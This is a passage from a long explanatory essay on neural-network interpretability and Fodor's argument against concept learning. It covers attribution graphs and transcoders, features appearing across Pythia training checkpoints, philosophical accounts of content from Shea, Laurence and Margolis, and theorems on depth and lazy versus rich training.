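Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended this work, according to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools. But the graphs cover only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. For a small 18-layer research model, the uncorrected replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Error nodes, which nobody can interpret, make up the difference. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software in scrambled spelling, it refused, but they could not trace the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error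 node.

The graphs also do not explain attention patterns. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model drew on that word and not another. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph can trace the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but does not show how the model recognised the correct option. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

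What counts as one feature is also unclear. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders produced narrower features. In the Dallas case, one of the "Texas" features responds mainly to law and government in Texas. The Texas step is therefore a group of features that the researchers put together, although they did so before measuring the effects of inhibiting it.

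The number of steps also depends on the method. In the 18-layer model, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders found a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it omits an interaction that the separate transcoders found, in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other.

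*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this weakness on a small network whose real circuit the researchers knew. The cross-layer transcoder could replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same behaviour. The penalty for active features encourages this, because letting an already active feature contribute to later layers adds less to the penalty than activating another feature there. Since this bias tends to hide intermediate steps, it gives more reason to doubt the direct connection from Dallas to Austin than to doubt the Texas step. The swap independently supports the Texas step, because it changed the original model's answer.

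Ameisen and colleagues also checked their graphs more generally by comparing a graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of switching off the first feature in the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that trained language models compute many features from others, not just in a few selected examples. The predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

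Other researchers doubt that extracted features are the right units. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) describes two posts in which the company Goodfire argued that individual units are easier to interpret than people had assumed. In one Goodfire test, removing the weakest 92 per cent of unit activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. If Goodfire is right, some of the structure in these graphs may come from the transcoder rather than the model.

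Two leading groups have turned away from the goal of explaining whole networks. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but Jack Lindsey (2026) reported in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that it now gives more priority to work that is likely to help with AI safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. These changes don't cast doubt on the individual circuits, but they make a full inventory of a language model's features and their parts unlikely any time soon. Work on intermediate concepts continues with other methods, such as the improved "Jacobian lens" that Ayonrinde and Lindsey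 (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*. It reads out the concepts at a model's intermediate layers without a dictionary of features, and in their tests it identified the intermediate results of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

### When features appear in training

Researchers can't tell from a trained network alone the order in which it acquired its features, so they use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points during training. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes the activations of several checkpoints as input at once. It has one shared list of features but a separate decoder for each checkpoint. If a feature's decoder vector for a checkpoint is close to zero, the model at that checkpoint has not yet learned the feature or has lost it.

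In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to two open Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 of the 154 available checkpoints, from the random starting state to the end of training at step 143,000, with 20 from before step 10,000. They mostly analyzed one middle layer of each model.

They found two kinds of feature. Some exist in the random network before training, drop sharply and recover around step 128, then gradually fade. Others start to form around step 1,000 and reach full strength at various later times. In the first two layers of the smaller model, most features are there from the beginning. Those layers deal largely with single tokens, and even a random network receives a different input for each token, so some simple features come first because the network doesn't have to learn them.

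Before training step 1,000, the models mainly learn how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Around that step, most features rotate almost perpendicular to their earlier direction. The crosscoder still counts each one as the same feature because the feature responds to the same text. A researcher who identified features by direction alone would conclude that nearly all of them were new.

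To compare timing with complexity, Ge and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was 0.309, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in timing. The ratings measure how complex a feature's meaning looks to a reader of the examples, not how many steps the network takes to compute it.

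The order is clearer for particular types of feature. In the larger model, features that respond to whatever follows a certain token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which become active when a pair of tokens starts to repeat, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also studied sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed before those that recognise phrases like "near the desk".

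Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied fewer checkpoints in more kinds of model. They chose four checkpoints each from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights, at points where the model's grammatical performance or activations changed markedly. In Pythia, accuracy at choosing the right verb form rose from about 50 per cent, or chance, to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so this rise happened between about steps 64 and 2,000, a period that includes when Ge and colleagues saw features begin to form.

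Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, and expressed the results as shares. A detector for the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34, one for plural nouns that describe people had 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Early in training, many of the important features responded to specific tokens, including fragments such as "-ans" in "vans". Later features more often responded to grammatical classes, and new features kept gaining importance long after accuracy had levelled off.

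These shares do not measure when a feature formed. The preposition feature may have existed at 4 billion tokens without yet affecting the verb. The researchers also estimated the effects from gradients, which they note does not strictly prove causation, and labelled the features by judgement.

BLOOM learned from text in many languages. At its early checkpoints, many features worked in only one language, such as a detector for the main verb in English, while the features it shared across languages mostly concerned punctuation. Later checkpoints had more shared features for grammar and meaning. But for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap between each language's ten most important features fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion training tokens, then rose between 55 billion and 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared less with the others, and most of what Hindi shared concerned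 punctuation or brackets.

Together, the studies support the claim that more abstract features tend to appear later in training, or at least to matter later. Exceptions include a BLOOM feature for the idea of a boss in several languages, which was already important at 6 billion tokens.

### Whether the later features need the earlier ones

Neither checkpoint study tests this directly. A crosscoder trained on one layer's output shows which features are present there, but not which of them the network used to compute the others. The researchers estimated or measured how removing features affects the model's answers, but not how it affects the other features. Bayazit and colleagues suggest extending their method from single features to circuits.

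Induction comes closest to showing that later features depend on earlier ones. To continue the second "Aunt" with "Sally", the model has to find the word that came after the first "Aunt". In the known mechanism, an earlier layer gives each token information about the one before it, so the first "Sally" is marked as following "Aunt". A later layer finds the token marked this way and predicts it. An induction feature that works this way needs the earlier information. Ge and colleagues point out that earlier research found this causal dependence between the attention components involved, and that the features in Pythia appeared in the matching order. In this case, then, the simpler features appear first and plausibly supply the input for the later ones.

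Lindsey and colleagues describe a possible case with a more abstract result. Haiku has general features for harmful requests, which are active mainly in conversations between a person and an assistant. These receive input from features for many particular kinds of harm, which are active mainly in ordinary text. A model is trained on ordinary text during pretraining, the first and longest stage, and on conversations largely during a later stage called fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues therefore infer that fine-tuning created the general features out of the particular ones. The connections support the claim that Haiku computes the general features from the particular ones, but the researchers did not check the timing by comparing checkpoints.

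To find out whether a network could have learned a feature without a simpler one, researchers would have to prevent the simpler feature from forming and see whether the other still appeared. None of these studies did so, and the claim that the simpler features are necessary has little support apart from theorems about learning certain artificial tasks through intermediate steps. Switching off a feature in a trained network doesn't test the claim, because the later layers developed with that feature available. A model that had never formed Texas features might have learned to go straight from Dallas to Austin, and Haiku may already have such a route. A model without Texas features would have to learn the same answer separately for Houston, San Antonio and every other city in Texas. The intermediate feature is therefore useful, but a network with enough weights and examples might not need it.

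## Whether a composed feature is a defined concept

A vision network computes curves from edges, and a language model computes "Austin" from Texas and the idea of a capital. Neither fact shows whether Fodor was right, because "curves are built from edges" can mean three things. The edges may compute the curve feature, meaning that the curve detector's activation can be calculated from the edge detectors' activations and the weights. They may define it, meaning that its content is a combination of edge contents, as the content of BACHELOR is a combination of UNMARRIED and MAN. Or they may only sustain it, meaning that the edge detectors cause the curve detector to respond reliably to curves without being part of what it represents.

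Fodor's argument works only if the edges define the curve. If they do, the curve's content could already be expressed by combining edges, and the network gained no expressive power by forming the detector. Computing the curve from edges is not enough to define it. InceptionV1 computes all its units, including its dog-head detectors, from the brightness of pixels. If that amounted to a definition, DOG HEAD would have one, and so would anything else a network can learn to recognise. But Fodor's 1981 argument depends on the claim that concepts such as DOG have no definitions. A Fodorian who calls the curve detector a mere combination of edges therefore needs a reason that does not apply equally to dogs.

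### What counts as a mistake

The toy curve unit adds up the outputs of five edge detectors and subtracts 3, so it becomes active when at least four of them match. Its response can be written in terms of edges as six conjunctions joined by OR, one for each combination that activates it. A shorter formula uses five conjunctions of four edges each, since it doesn't matter whether the remaining edge is there. The two formulas agree on all 32 combinations of edges, but the unit contains neither formula, only five weights and a constant.

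Such a formula describes when the unit responds. It also gives the unit's content only if the unit's response is correct whenever the formula is true. Gravel, as before, can switch on all five detectors. If the unit means "at least four of these five edges are present", its response to gravel is correct, and it can only be wrong when one of the edge detectors is. But if it means "there is a curve here", responding to gravel is an error even though the formula is true, so the formula does not define the unit's content.

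A longer formula can deal with gravel, as the version of the toy unit with negative weights does. But other images will fool the longer formula, just as tiny changes to a drawing fool the real curve detectors. This looks like Fodor's series of failed definitions of "paint". Curves are unusually well suited to definition, though, because a short enough piece of a curve is almost straight. A geometer can therefore define a curve in terms of tiny straight pieces whose direction changes steadily. No such fact connects dogs with edges, so even if edges define the content of curve detectors, they may not define the content of dog-head detectors.

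Fodor later developed a theory of content to distinguish mistakes from correct responses. As Laurence and Margolis explain it, DOG means dogs because dogs reliably cause people to think DOG, and anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. For example, a driver who sees a large cat run across the road at night may think DOG. Cats would not have this effect if dogs did not, but dogs would still cause people to think DOG if nobody ever mistook a cat for one. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence.

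It is hard to apply to the toy unit. In the version with negative weights, the arch activates the unit and gravel does not, so the response to arches does not depend on the response to gravel. But changing the five negative weights from −1 to +1 and subtracting 8 instead of 3 would reverse the result. Gravel, which switches on all ten detectors, would give 10 − 8 = 2, while the arch would give 5 − 8 = −3 and an output of zero. The wiring therefore allows either response without the other. An asymmetry appears only in how a real curve detector developed. Training strengthened its weights because responding to curves helped the network name objects, and any response to gravel was a by-product. Whether the detector makes mistakes may therefore depend on its history, which nobody can read off the weights.

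Comparing networks is another way to test whether the lower features define a composed feature's content. The real curve detectors work mainly from lines and small curves, while the toy unit works from plain edges. If the inputs defined the content, the two would represent different things even if they responded to the same images. Olah and colleagues treat curve detectors in differently built networks as the same feature, which makes sense if the lower features only sustain the response. But this isn't an independent argument, because researchers identify features mainly by what they respond to.

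### Whether the edges are parts of the curve representation

The concept BROWN COW has BROWN as a part. In papers with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988 and Brian McLaughlin in 1990, Fodor argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with neural networks. He held that one representation is a genuine constituent of another only if it occurs every time the other does. On this view, nobody can think BROWN COW without thinking BROWN. A person who thinks that a brown cow is in the garden can conclude that something brown is in the garden because the first thought already contains BROWN.

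The toy unit fails this test. When a leaf hides part of the arch, the curve unit is active although one edge detector is off. Any of the five could be the one that is off, so no edge detector is active every time the curve unit is. Later units, such as a circle detector, also cannot recover which edge was missing, because an output of 1 from the curve unit could come from any of five combinations. The edge detectors that did respond are active in an earlier layer, where they cause the curve unit's activation but are not part of it. In *Minimal Rationalism*, the philosopher Andy Clark makes the same point about connectionist networks in general, saying that they represent complex contents by new patterns of activation that need not contain the patterns for the components.

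Some layers come closer to having parts. If a layer has two features side by side, a later unit could respond to either one separately, as someone can pick BROWN out of BROWN COW. A larger autoencoder, however, might merge the two into a single feature. Fodor and McLaughlin would not have counted the separate features as parts, because they held that the components of such a pattern are not actually present in it as separate symbols.

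The lack of parts does not refute Fodor, however, because DAX, as a stored name for SMALL OR RED, also has no parts and adds nothing to the closure. Whether a representation has parts concerns how the network represents a curve, and it doesn't settle whether the curve detector's content is new. That again depends on whether the content is "curve" or "four of these five edges".

### Fodor's dilemma and NETtalk

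Connectionists hold that mental representations are distributed, so that each is a pattern across many units. Nicholas Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, presents Fodor's reply as a dilemma about what they are distributed over. If they are distributed over neurons, connectionism is only a theory of how the brain implements thoughts, and nobody ever believed that each thought has its own neuron. If they are distributed over other representations, they are complex representations made of simpler ones. Fodor thought this was the old programme of building concepts out of primitives, which had already failed for lack of definitions.

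Laurence and Margolis partly agree. They think that networks whose units stand for "microfeatures", small properties that are supposed to make up a concept together, face the same objections as definitions and prototypes. The curve circuit seems to be such a network. The better researchers can label its early units as detectors of edges and lines, the more its later units look like concepts built from simpler ones, as in the older theories.

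Shea answers that units can also carry information without representing anything. One thing carries information about another if its presence changes the probability of the other, so almost everything carries information about many things. Representation requires more, because a representation can be true or false, or satisfied or not. Shea's example is a colour-sorting network built by Laakso and Cottrell. Its input for each colour patch was the amount of light the patch reflected at 12 wavelengths. Each reading was converted to a number from 0 to 255 and then to eight binary digits, so 211 became 11010011 and the whole patch became 96 digits. Shea argues that a single digit carries information but doesn't represent anything. This seems truer of the last digit, which shows only whether the reading is odd or even, than of the first, which shows whether it is at least 128.

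His main example is NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to convert written English into a code for its pronunciation. The network had a hidden layer between its input and output, with weights that started out random. Before training, the activations in this layer carried information about the text but did not fall into any relevant groups. After training, they formed two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. Spelling alone does not determine whether a letter is a vowel or a consonant, since "y" is a consonant in "yes" and a vowel in "happy". The grouping arose because it was a useful step toward the right pronunciation.

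Shea argues that by Fodor's own theory the hidden layer now represents vowels. The vowel group also responds to certain shapes of text, but the network would not have learned to respond to those shapes if they had not correlated with vowels. Shea's own theory, infotel semantics, gives the same result. It assigns a representation the content that explains why training made the network's behaviour successful. The input text had content from the start, but it only helped to cause a reliable response to vowels and did not define VOWEL as a complicated property of strings of letters.

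Shea concludes from this that the units that explain how a representation develops need not represent anything themselves, and that Fodor's dilemma leaves out this possibility. Fodor assumed that any psychological process that produces a new representation must be explicable as a rational step from what earlier representations mean. If NETtalk's hidden layer represented nothing before training, it had no earlier meaning to start from. Yet training was a psychological process, unlike a blow to the head, because it responded to evidence about pronunciation.

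A Fodorian could object that the people who trained NETtalk had supplied the contents, because its correct outputs already stood for phonemes, the individual sounds of English. VOWEL could then be defined disjunctively, as the sound in "bit" or the sound in "bat" and so on. This is a fair objection to using NETtalk as the main example, but it has less force against curve detectors, because none of InceptionV1's training labels stood for curves or particular kinds of curve.

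The training rule itself also supports Shea. Gradient descent changes each weight by an amount that depends on two numbers, the activation of the lower unit and the effect that raising the upper unit's sum would have on the error:

change in weight = −(learning rate) × (activation of lower unit) × (effect on error)

With a learning rate of 0.1, an activation of 0.5 and an effect of −2, the weight rises by 0.1, whether the lower unit detects edges, detects fur or responds to nothing in particular. The rule also changes all the layers together, so the network doesn't acquire a complete set of edge detectors before it starts combining them.

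Some researchers have nevertheless described training as a numerical form of hypothesis testing, in which each setting of the weights is a guess tested by its error. Clark replies that a network's early guesses are not expressed in a stock of meaningful symbols, so no such stock limits what it can learn. But he grants Fodor that learning cannot increase a system's representational potential. That concession is about what the architecture could come to represent, not what the network represents at a given time, which is the subject of Shea's claim.

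Shea finds the same kind of change in people. Within half an hour of birth, babies prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. Morton and Johnson theorise that this inborn tendency gives a second system the examples it needs to learn individual faces. A baby learns to recognise John by picking up what the different views of his face have in common. No earlier representation defines JOHN, and evolution could not have prepared the baby for him in particular. Seeing John doesn't merely trigger a ready-made concept either, because what the baby learns depends on what John looks like.

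According to Shea, Carey's account of counting has a similar leap when the child lines up the count list with the sizes of small sets. If the meanings of the child's earlier representations do not explain this step, Carey has an answer to Rey's charge of circularity. But then the step is less like the inference Carey describes. If the child does draw a general conclusion from examples, she has to be able to think it, and Fodor's question about where its concepts came from still needs an answer.

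### Sustaining mechanisms

Shea builds on an answer to Fodor that Laurence and Margolis have defended since around 2000. They ask what a mind has to be like to have a primitive concept, and then how it could come to be like that. For the sake of argument, they use Fodor's own theory of content, on which the concept ZEBRA means zebras because of how zebras cause it, whatever a person believes about them. That causal connection still depends on something, which they call a sustaining mechanism.

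Their example works much like Carey's kangaroo. A child who sees zebras for the first time creates a new symbol, stores their appearance and assumes that they share something hidden. A horse in poor light may then make her think ZEBRA, but she will change her mind when she learns more about the animal. The stored appearance and the assumption tie her symbol to zebras rather than to everything that looks like one. Neither is part of what ZEBRA means, so another person could have the same concept but recognise zebras in a different way.

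Children seem to have the tendencies this requires. In experiments by Barbara Landau and her colleagues, three-year-olds heard a made-up name for an object and then said which other objects had that name. They accepted objects of the same shape 95 per cent of the time and objects of a different shape 60 per cent of the time. Gelman and Wellman found that four- and five-year-olds were more likely to think a dog would stop being a dog, or stop behaving like one, if it lost its blood and bones than if it lost its fur.

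The line detectors beneath a curve detector resemble the zebra's stored appearance in that they explain why the curve detector responds to curves, but other detectors could do the same job. However, a trained network has no counterpart to the child's readiness to change her mind. If gravel activates the curve detector, the activation stays until the image changes, unless other units happen to inhibit it. The network's standard for correction lay in its training, when a response that led to the wrong label changed the weights. That training has ended, whereas the child's standard for correcting herself is part of how she now thinks about zebras.

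In 2008 Fodor replied that learning a sustaining mechanism is not the same as learning a concept. In his example, the ancient Greeks could think about stars even though they believed that stars were holes in the heavens. Their theory was false, so it seems to have been luck that it connected them with stars. He also imagined someone who is dropped on his head and thereby acquires a theory of the planets, and with it the concept PLANET, without having learned the theory or the concept. Margolis and Laurence answer that such cases show only that some ways of acquiring a sustaining mechanism are not learning, which does not prove that concepts cannot be learned.

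Fodor also challenged them to say what learning is, if it is not hypothesis testing. They decline to define it, and point out that Fodor of all people should not demand a definition. They list three marks of typical learning: the mind changes in response to its surroundings, the system that changes has the function of responding in this way, and what a person experiences is related in meaning to what the person learns. Training a vision network has the first two marks and plausibly the third, since photographs of curved things produce curve detectors. This doesn't conflict with Shea's claim, because photographs and detectors can be related in meaning even though the rule that changes the weights does not depend on meaning.

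### Abstraction in deep networks

The philosopher Cameron Buckner offered an explanation of why a network needs several layers in his 2018 article "Empiricism without Magic". He connects deep convolutional networks with an old problem for empiricists such as Locke, who held that people form the general idea of a triangle from experience of particular ones. Every triangle anyone has seen has definite angles, so it was hard to see how experience could lead to an idea that covers them all. Buckner argues that the layers of a deep network get from particular examples to a general idea by repeatedly transforming their input, picking out useful combinations of features and discarding irrelevant differences, such as an object's position or the angle of view. He calls this process transformational abstraction.

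In InceptionV1's pairs of edge detectors, for example, an edge gives a detector a sum of 3 or −3 before ReLU, depending on which side is light, and a plain patch without an edge gives 0. Because 0 lies between the two edge values, any range that includes both kinds of edge also includes the plain patches. The next layer turns both 3 and −3 into 3 and leaves 0 as it is, so a unit can then separate edges from plain patches with one threshold.

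Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, explain why a change in a learner's sense of similarity might matter to the dispute with Fodor. Quine had suggested that people are born with a sense of which colours are alike, and that a child learns "yellow" by finding the boundaries of a region in this space of similarities. She doesn't need a prior concept of what all yellow things share. But Clatterbuck and Gentry argue that a version of Fodor's objection still applies. If the space never changes and concepts have to be connected regions without gaps or dents, the regions available at the start limit what she can learn. They therefore propose that learning can transform the space itself, and they use models from machine learning to show how this might happen.

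Fodor could reply that the new space is still a function of the old one. In the example, EDGE is just LIGHT ON THE LEFT OR LIGHT ON THE RIGHT, which a learner with OR could express from the beginning. The transformation makes the concept much easier to learn, but it doesn't show that the concept was previously impossible to express. The case for a new concept is stronger for objects such as dogs, which nobody can define, but it rests on Laurence and Margolis's point that the early features may sustain the later one without defining it, not on the transformation alone.

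Buckner presents deep networks as support for empiricism, the view that general methods of learning produce most of what people know. Laurence and Margolis argue in their 2024 book *The Building Blocks of Thought* that many concepts are innate or come from innate mechanisms specialised for particular subjects, but they reject Fodor's radical concept nativism. The two sides disagree about how much has to be in place before learning starts, but neither accepts that learners can only recombine the primitive concepts they are born with.

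### Innate attractors

Rule and Piantadosi summarise Fodor's late account of how people acquire concepts, which has two stages. In the first, a person meets several doorknobs and forms a stereotype of them. Fodor accepted that this is learning, but he did not count a stereotype as a concept. In the second stage, the brain moves from the stereotype to the concept DOORKNOB by a biological process, "a kind of thing that our sort of brain tissue just does". Fodor suggested thinking of this process in terms of attractors, which are states that a system settles into from any nearby state, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. If the stereotype is close enough to the DOORKNOB attractor, the brain settles there without further learning.

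The attractor theory improves on triggering by an arbitrary stimulus because doorknobs, unlike giraffes, produce a stereotype near the right valley. This explains why people acquire the concept of a doorknob from doorknobs. The theory also avoids the odd claim Fodor used to explain this in 1998, that being a doorknob just means having the property that human minds latch on to when they meet typical doorknobs. Laurence and Margolis found that claim too clever, since doorknobs are also the things from which people can best learn what doorknobs are like. But the attractor theory requires a valley for every concept people might acquire, including concepts of things nobody has invented yet. Shea objects that this still makes far too much innate.

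Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every vision model they examined carefully. Most vision models learn from photographs full of curves, so this finding does not show that the models' design alone is responsible. A nativist might suggest that networks settle into curve detection because their design has a valley there. Researchers do picture training as movement across a landscape, but each location is a setting of the weights, rather than a brain state as in Fodor's picture, and the height is the network's error. More importantly, unlike in Fodor's picture, the training images and labels help determine where the valleys are, so a network trained on pictures without curves would face a different landscape.

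Clark uses the same landscape to describe a milder nativism. Evolution may have given people a starting point in that landscape from which ordinary experience leads quickly to certain kinds of knowledge. It need not have supplied the knowledge itself or the concepts for stating it. Fodor allowed that learning and maturation might reshape his attractors, and the more they do, the less the process he describes differs from the learning it was supposed to replace.

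### Whether new representations come too cheaply

Shea's reply and the account of sustaining mechanisms both hold that causal connections do much to determine content. Jedediah Allen and Mark Bickhard criticize this idea in a commentary published with Carey's *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011). They argue that if a state represented whatever it regularly varied with, new representations would be trivial to make, because almost any processing of input produces new correlations. Fodor would then have had no puzzle to solve. They conclude that correlation alone cannot be content.

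The objection helps nativists, who can say that training produces new correlations but not new contents. But Allen and Bickhard are not nativists. They point out that evolution must have produced representations from something that did not represent, and they ask why a child's development could not do the same. Carey replies that learning works on representations and so needs some to begin with. If infants have representations they did not learn, she says, those are innate in her sense. Shea would dispute that learning needs initial representations, because on his account NETtalk's hidden layer had none of its own when it started to learn.

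Random networks show that the worry about correlations is justified. Ge and colleagues found that language models have some features before any training. Similarly, a unit with random weights in a vision network will respond to some arbitrary mixture of edges. If correlation were enough for representation, the unit would already represent that mixture, and training would only replace one representation with another.

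Unlike the curve detectors, the random unit has no use. Later layers of InceptionV1 use the curve detectors to find circles and spirals, and training shaped the detectors and those later layers together. In Shea's theory, this use helps determine a detector's content. The same is true in Carey's theory, where content depends on both a symbol's causal connections with the world and its role in the mind. If they are right, edges alone cannot define the content of a curve detector. For example, two networks could have identical weights from edges to a unit, but one could use the unit to find wheels and the other to recognise gravel. The same formula over edges would describe both units, but a response to gravel would be correct only in the second network.

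Fodor objected to theories that make a representation's content depend on its use. If every use counts, any change in a person's beliefs changes all her concepts, and no two people ever share one. In a network, retraining a single later layer would change what the curve detectors represent, even if they responded to every image exactly as before. To avoid this, a defender of such a theory has to specify which uses matter. Carey suggests that in bootstrapping, the uses that matter come from a symbol's original place among other symbols, such as the position of "seven" in the count list, but a curve detector never had such a place.

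## Three measures of expressive power applied to networks

People who agree about what a curve detector represents could still disagree about whether a network gains expressive power by forming one. "Expressive power" could mean everything the architecture could compute under some setting of its weights, what one more unit could compute from the network's current features, or what the network could learn from a realistic number of examples. Training cannot expand what the architecture could compute, but it can greatly expand what one more unit could compute. Some functions that would at first take too many examples to learn also become learnable once the network has learned simpler ones.

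### What the architecture could compute

In 1989 the mathematician George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, provided the layer has enough units. Mathematicians call this universal approximation. Cybenko's units had an S-shaped response, but the result also holds for ReLU. With a single input, this is because each ReLU unit adds at most one bend to a straight line, and a line with enough bends can closely follow any continuous curve.

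"Enough" can be a very large number, and *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) surveys a series of results in which depth reduces it exponentially. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1. Two ReLU units can produce a single peak:

2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

A layer of two units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. If a second layer applies the same function to the first layer's output, the result has two peaks, because that output passes 0.5 once on its way up and once on its way down. Each further layer doubles the number of peaks, so ten layers of two units each produce 512. A network with only one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to produce the same graph, because the graph has 1,023 bends and each unit can add at most one.

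In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) turned this idea into a general theorem. For every whole number k, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, but that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 units, while a 20-layer network would need more than a million to get below that error. A shallow network with enough units could still compute the function, so depth changes only how many units are needed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the theorem concerns approximation, not optimization, so it doesn't guarantee that training would find the deep solution.

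A particular network has a fixed number of units, which limits its range. Telgarsky also proved that, with enough data points relative to the number of weights and layers, even the best setting of the weights misclassifies at least a quarter of the points for most random ways of dividing them into two classes. Adding units would widen the range, and Fodor could have compared this to growth in a child's working memory. According to Rule and Piantadosi, he regarded such growth as a possible way to acquire concepts without learning them.

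The range of an architecture corresponds to Rey's possessed concepts, which a mind could come to use whether or not it ever does. Carey objects that possession in this sense is empty, and her objection applies to networks too. An untrained network "possesses" a curve detector, but also detectors for countless useless patterns.

### What one more unit could compute

Suppose a network has two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and a new unit that turns on if a weighted sum of the two exceeds a threshold. Researchers call such a unit a linear readout. Two features have four combinations of values, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible on/off functions of them. A linear readout can compute 14 of these, including AND, OR and "x1 but not x2".

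The two exceptions are XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and its opposite. To compute XOR, each weight must exceed the threshold, but their sum must not. This is possible only if the threshold is negative, but then the unit would also turn on when both inputs are 0.

Now add a hidden feature, h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The readout can then compute XOR as x1 + x2 − 2h:

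| x1 | x2 | h | x1 + x2 − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reversing the signs gives the opposite of XOR, so the readout can now compute all 16 functions. The effect is larger with more inputs. The learner of "dax" could build 256 categories from three primitives, but a single readout of those three can compute only 104. Adding four hidden features is enough to compute all 256: one for each pair of inputs, which is on when both are on, and one that is on when all three are.

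A Fodorian would reply that a learner could already have built h, since it is only a name for x1 AND x2, as DAX is for SMALL OR RED. This is right for a learner who can combine concepts any number of times. But a readout combines its inputs only once, and XOR takes two steps, the first of which the hidden feature does in advance. So the expressive power of the current features grows only because later combining is limited. Every real network has such a limit, since it has a fixed number of layers.

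The network doesn't have to learn the hidden feature. A unit with arbitrary weights, such as r = ReLU(0.7x1 + 0.4x2 − 0.5), works just as well, because 2x1 + x2 − 5r equals XOR. Finding out what training contributes therefore requires comparing trained features with random ones.

### Lazy and rich training

Training does not always change a network's features much. In a very wide network with the usual scaling, so many units contribute to the output that gradient descent can fit the data by changing each weight only slightly. The hidden units then respond to each input almost exactly as they did before training. Researchers call this the lazy regime. As *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains, training in this regime is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. The measure of similarity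 stays fixed. In the rich regime, training changes the hidden features, and the measure of similarity changes with them to suit the task.

The scale of a network's output matters as well as its width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that scaling up the output tends to make training lazy even in a network of ordinary width, while scaling it down makes training richer. If the designer multiplies the output by 1,000, a weight needs to move only about a thousandth as far to have the same effect on the answer. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between the two regimes and finds that networks somewhere in the middle generalise best on some tasks.

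The distinction also depends on what counts as a feature. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) defines features that evolve during training even in lazy networks, although it states that in a lazy network with one hidden layer, that layer's activations stay random and fixed.

Lazy training fits Fodor's picture closely. The network has a fixed stock of features, and the data only determine how much weight each one gets, much as the evidence about "dax" only shifted belief among fixed hypotheses. It also resembles the case that worried Clatterbuck and Gentry, in which a learner's sense of similarity never changes. Rich training fits Fodor's picture less well because the stock of features changes. The networks described earlier evidently underwent rich training, since random weights would not have given InceptionV1 its family of curve detectors, and most features in the Pythia language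 models turned almost perpendicular to their earlier directions.

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that fixed random features cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU unit. Their result covers weighted sums of almost any features chosen at random in advance, including the outputs of whole multilayer networks. To keep the average squared error below 1/50 for a suitable target unit with d inputs, either the number of features or the size of their weights must grow exponentially with d. Gradient descent easily learns a single ReLU unit if it can adjust the unit's weights, although the proofs usually leave out the unit's constant term.

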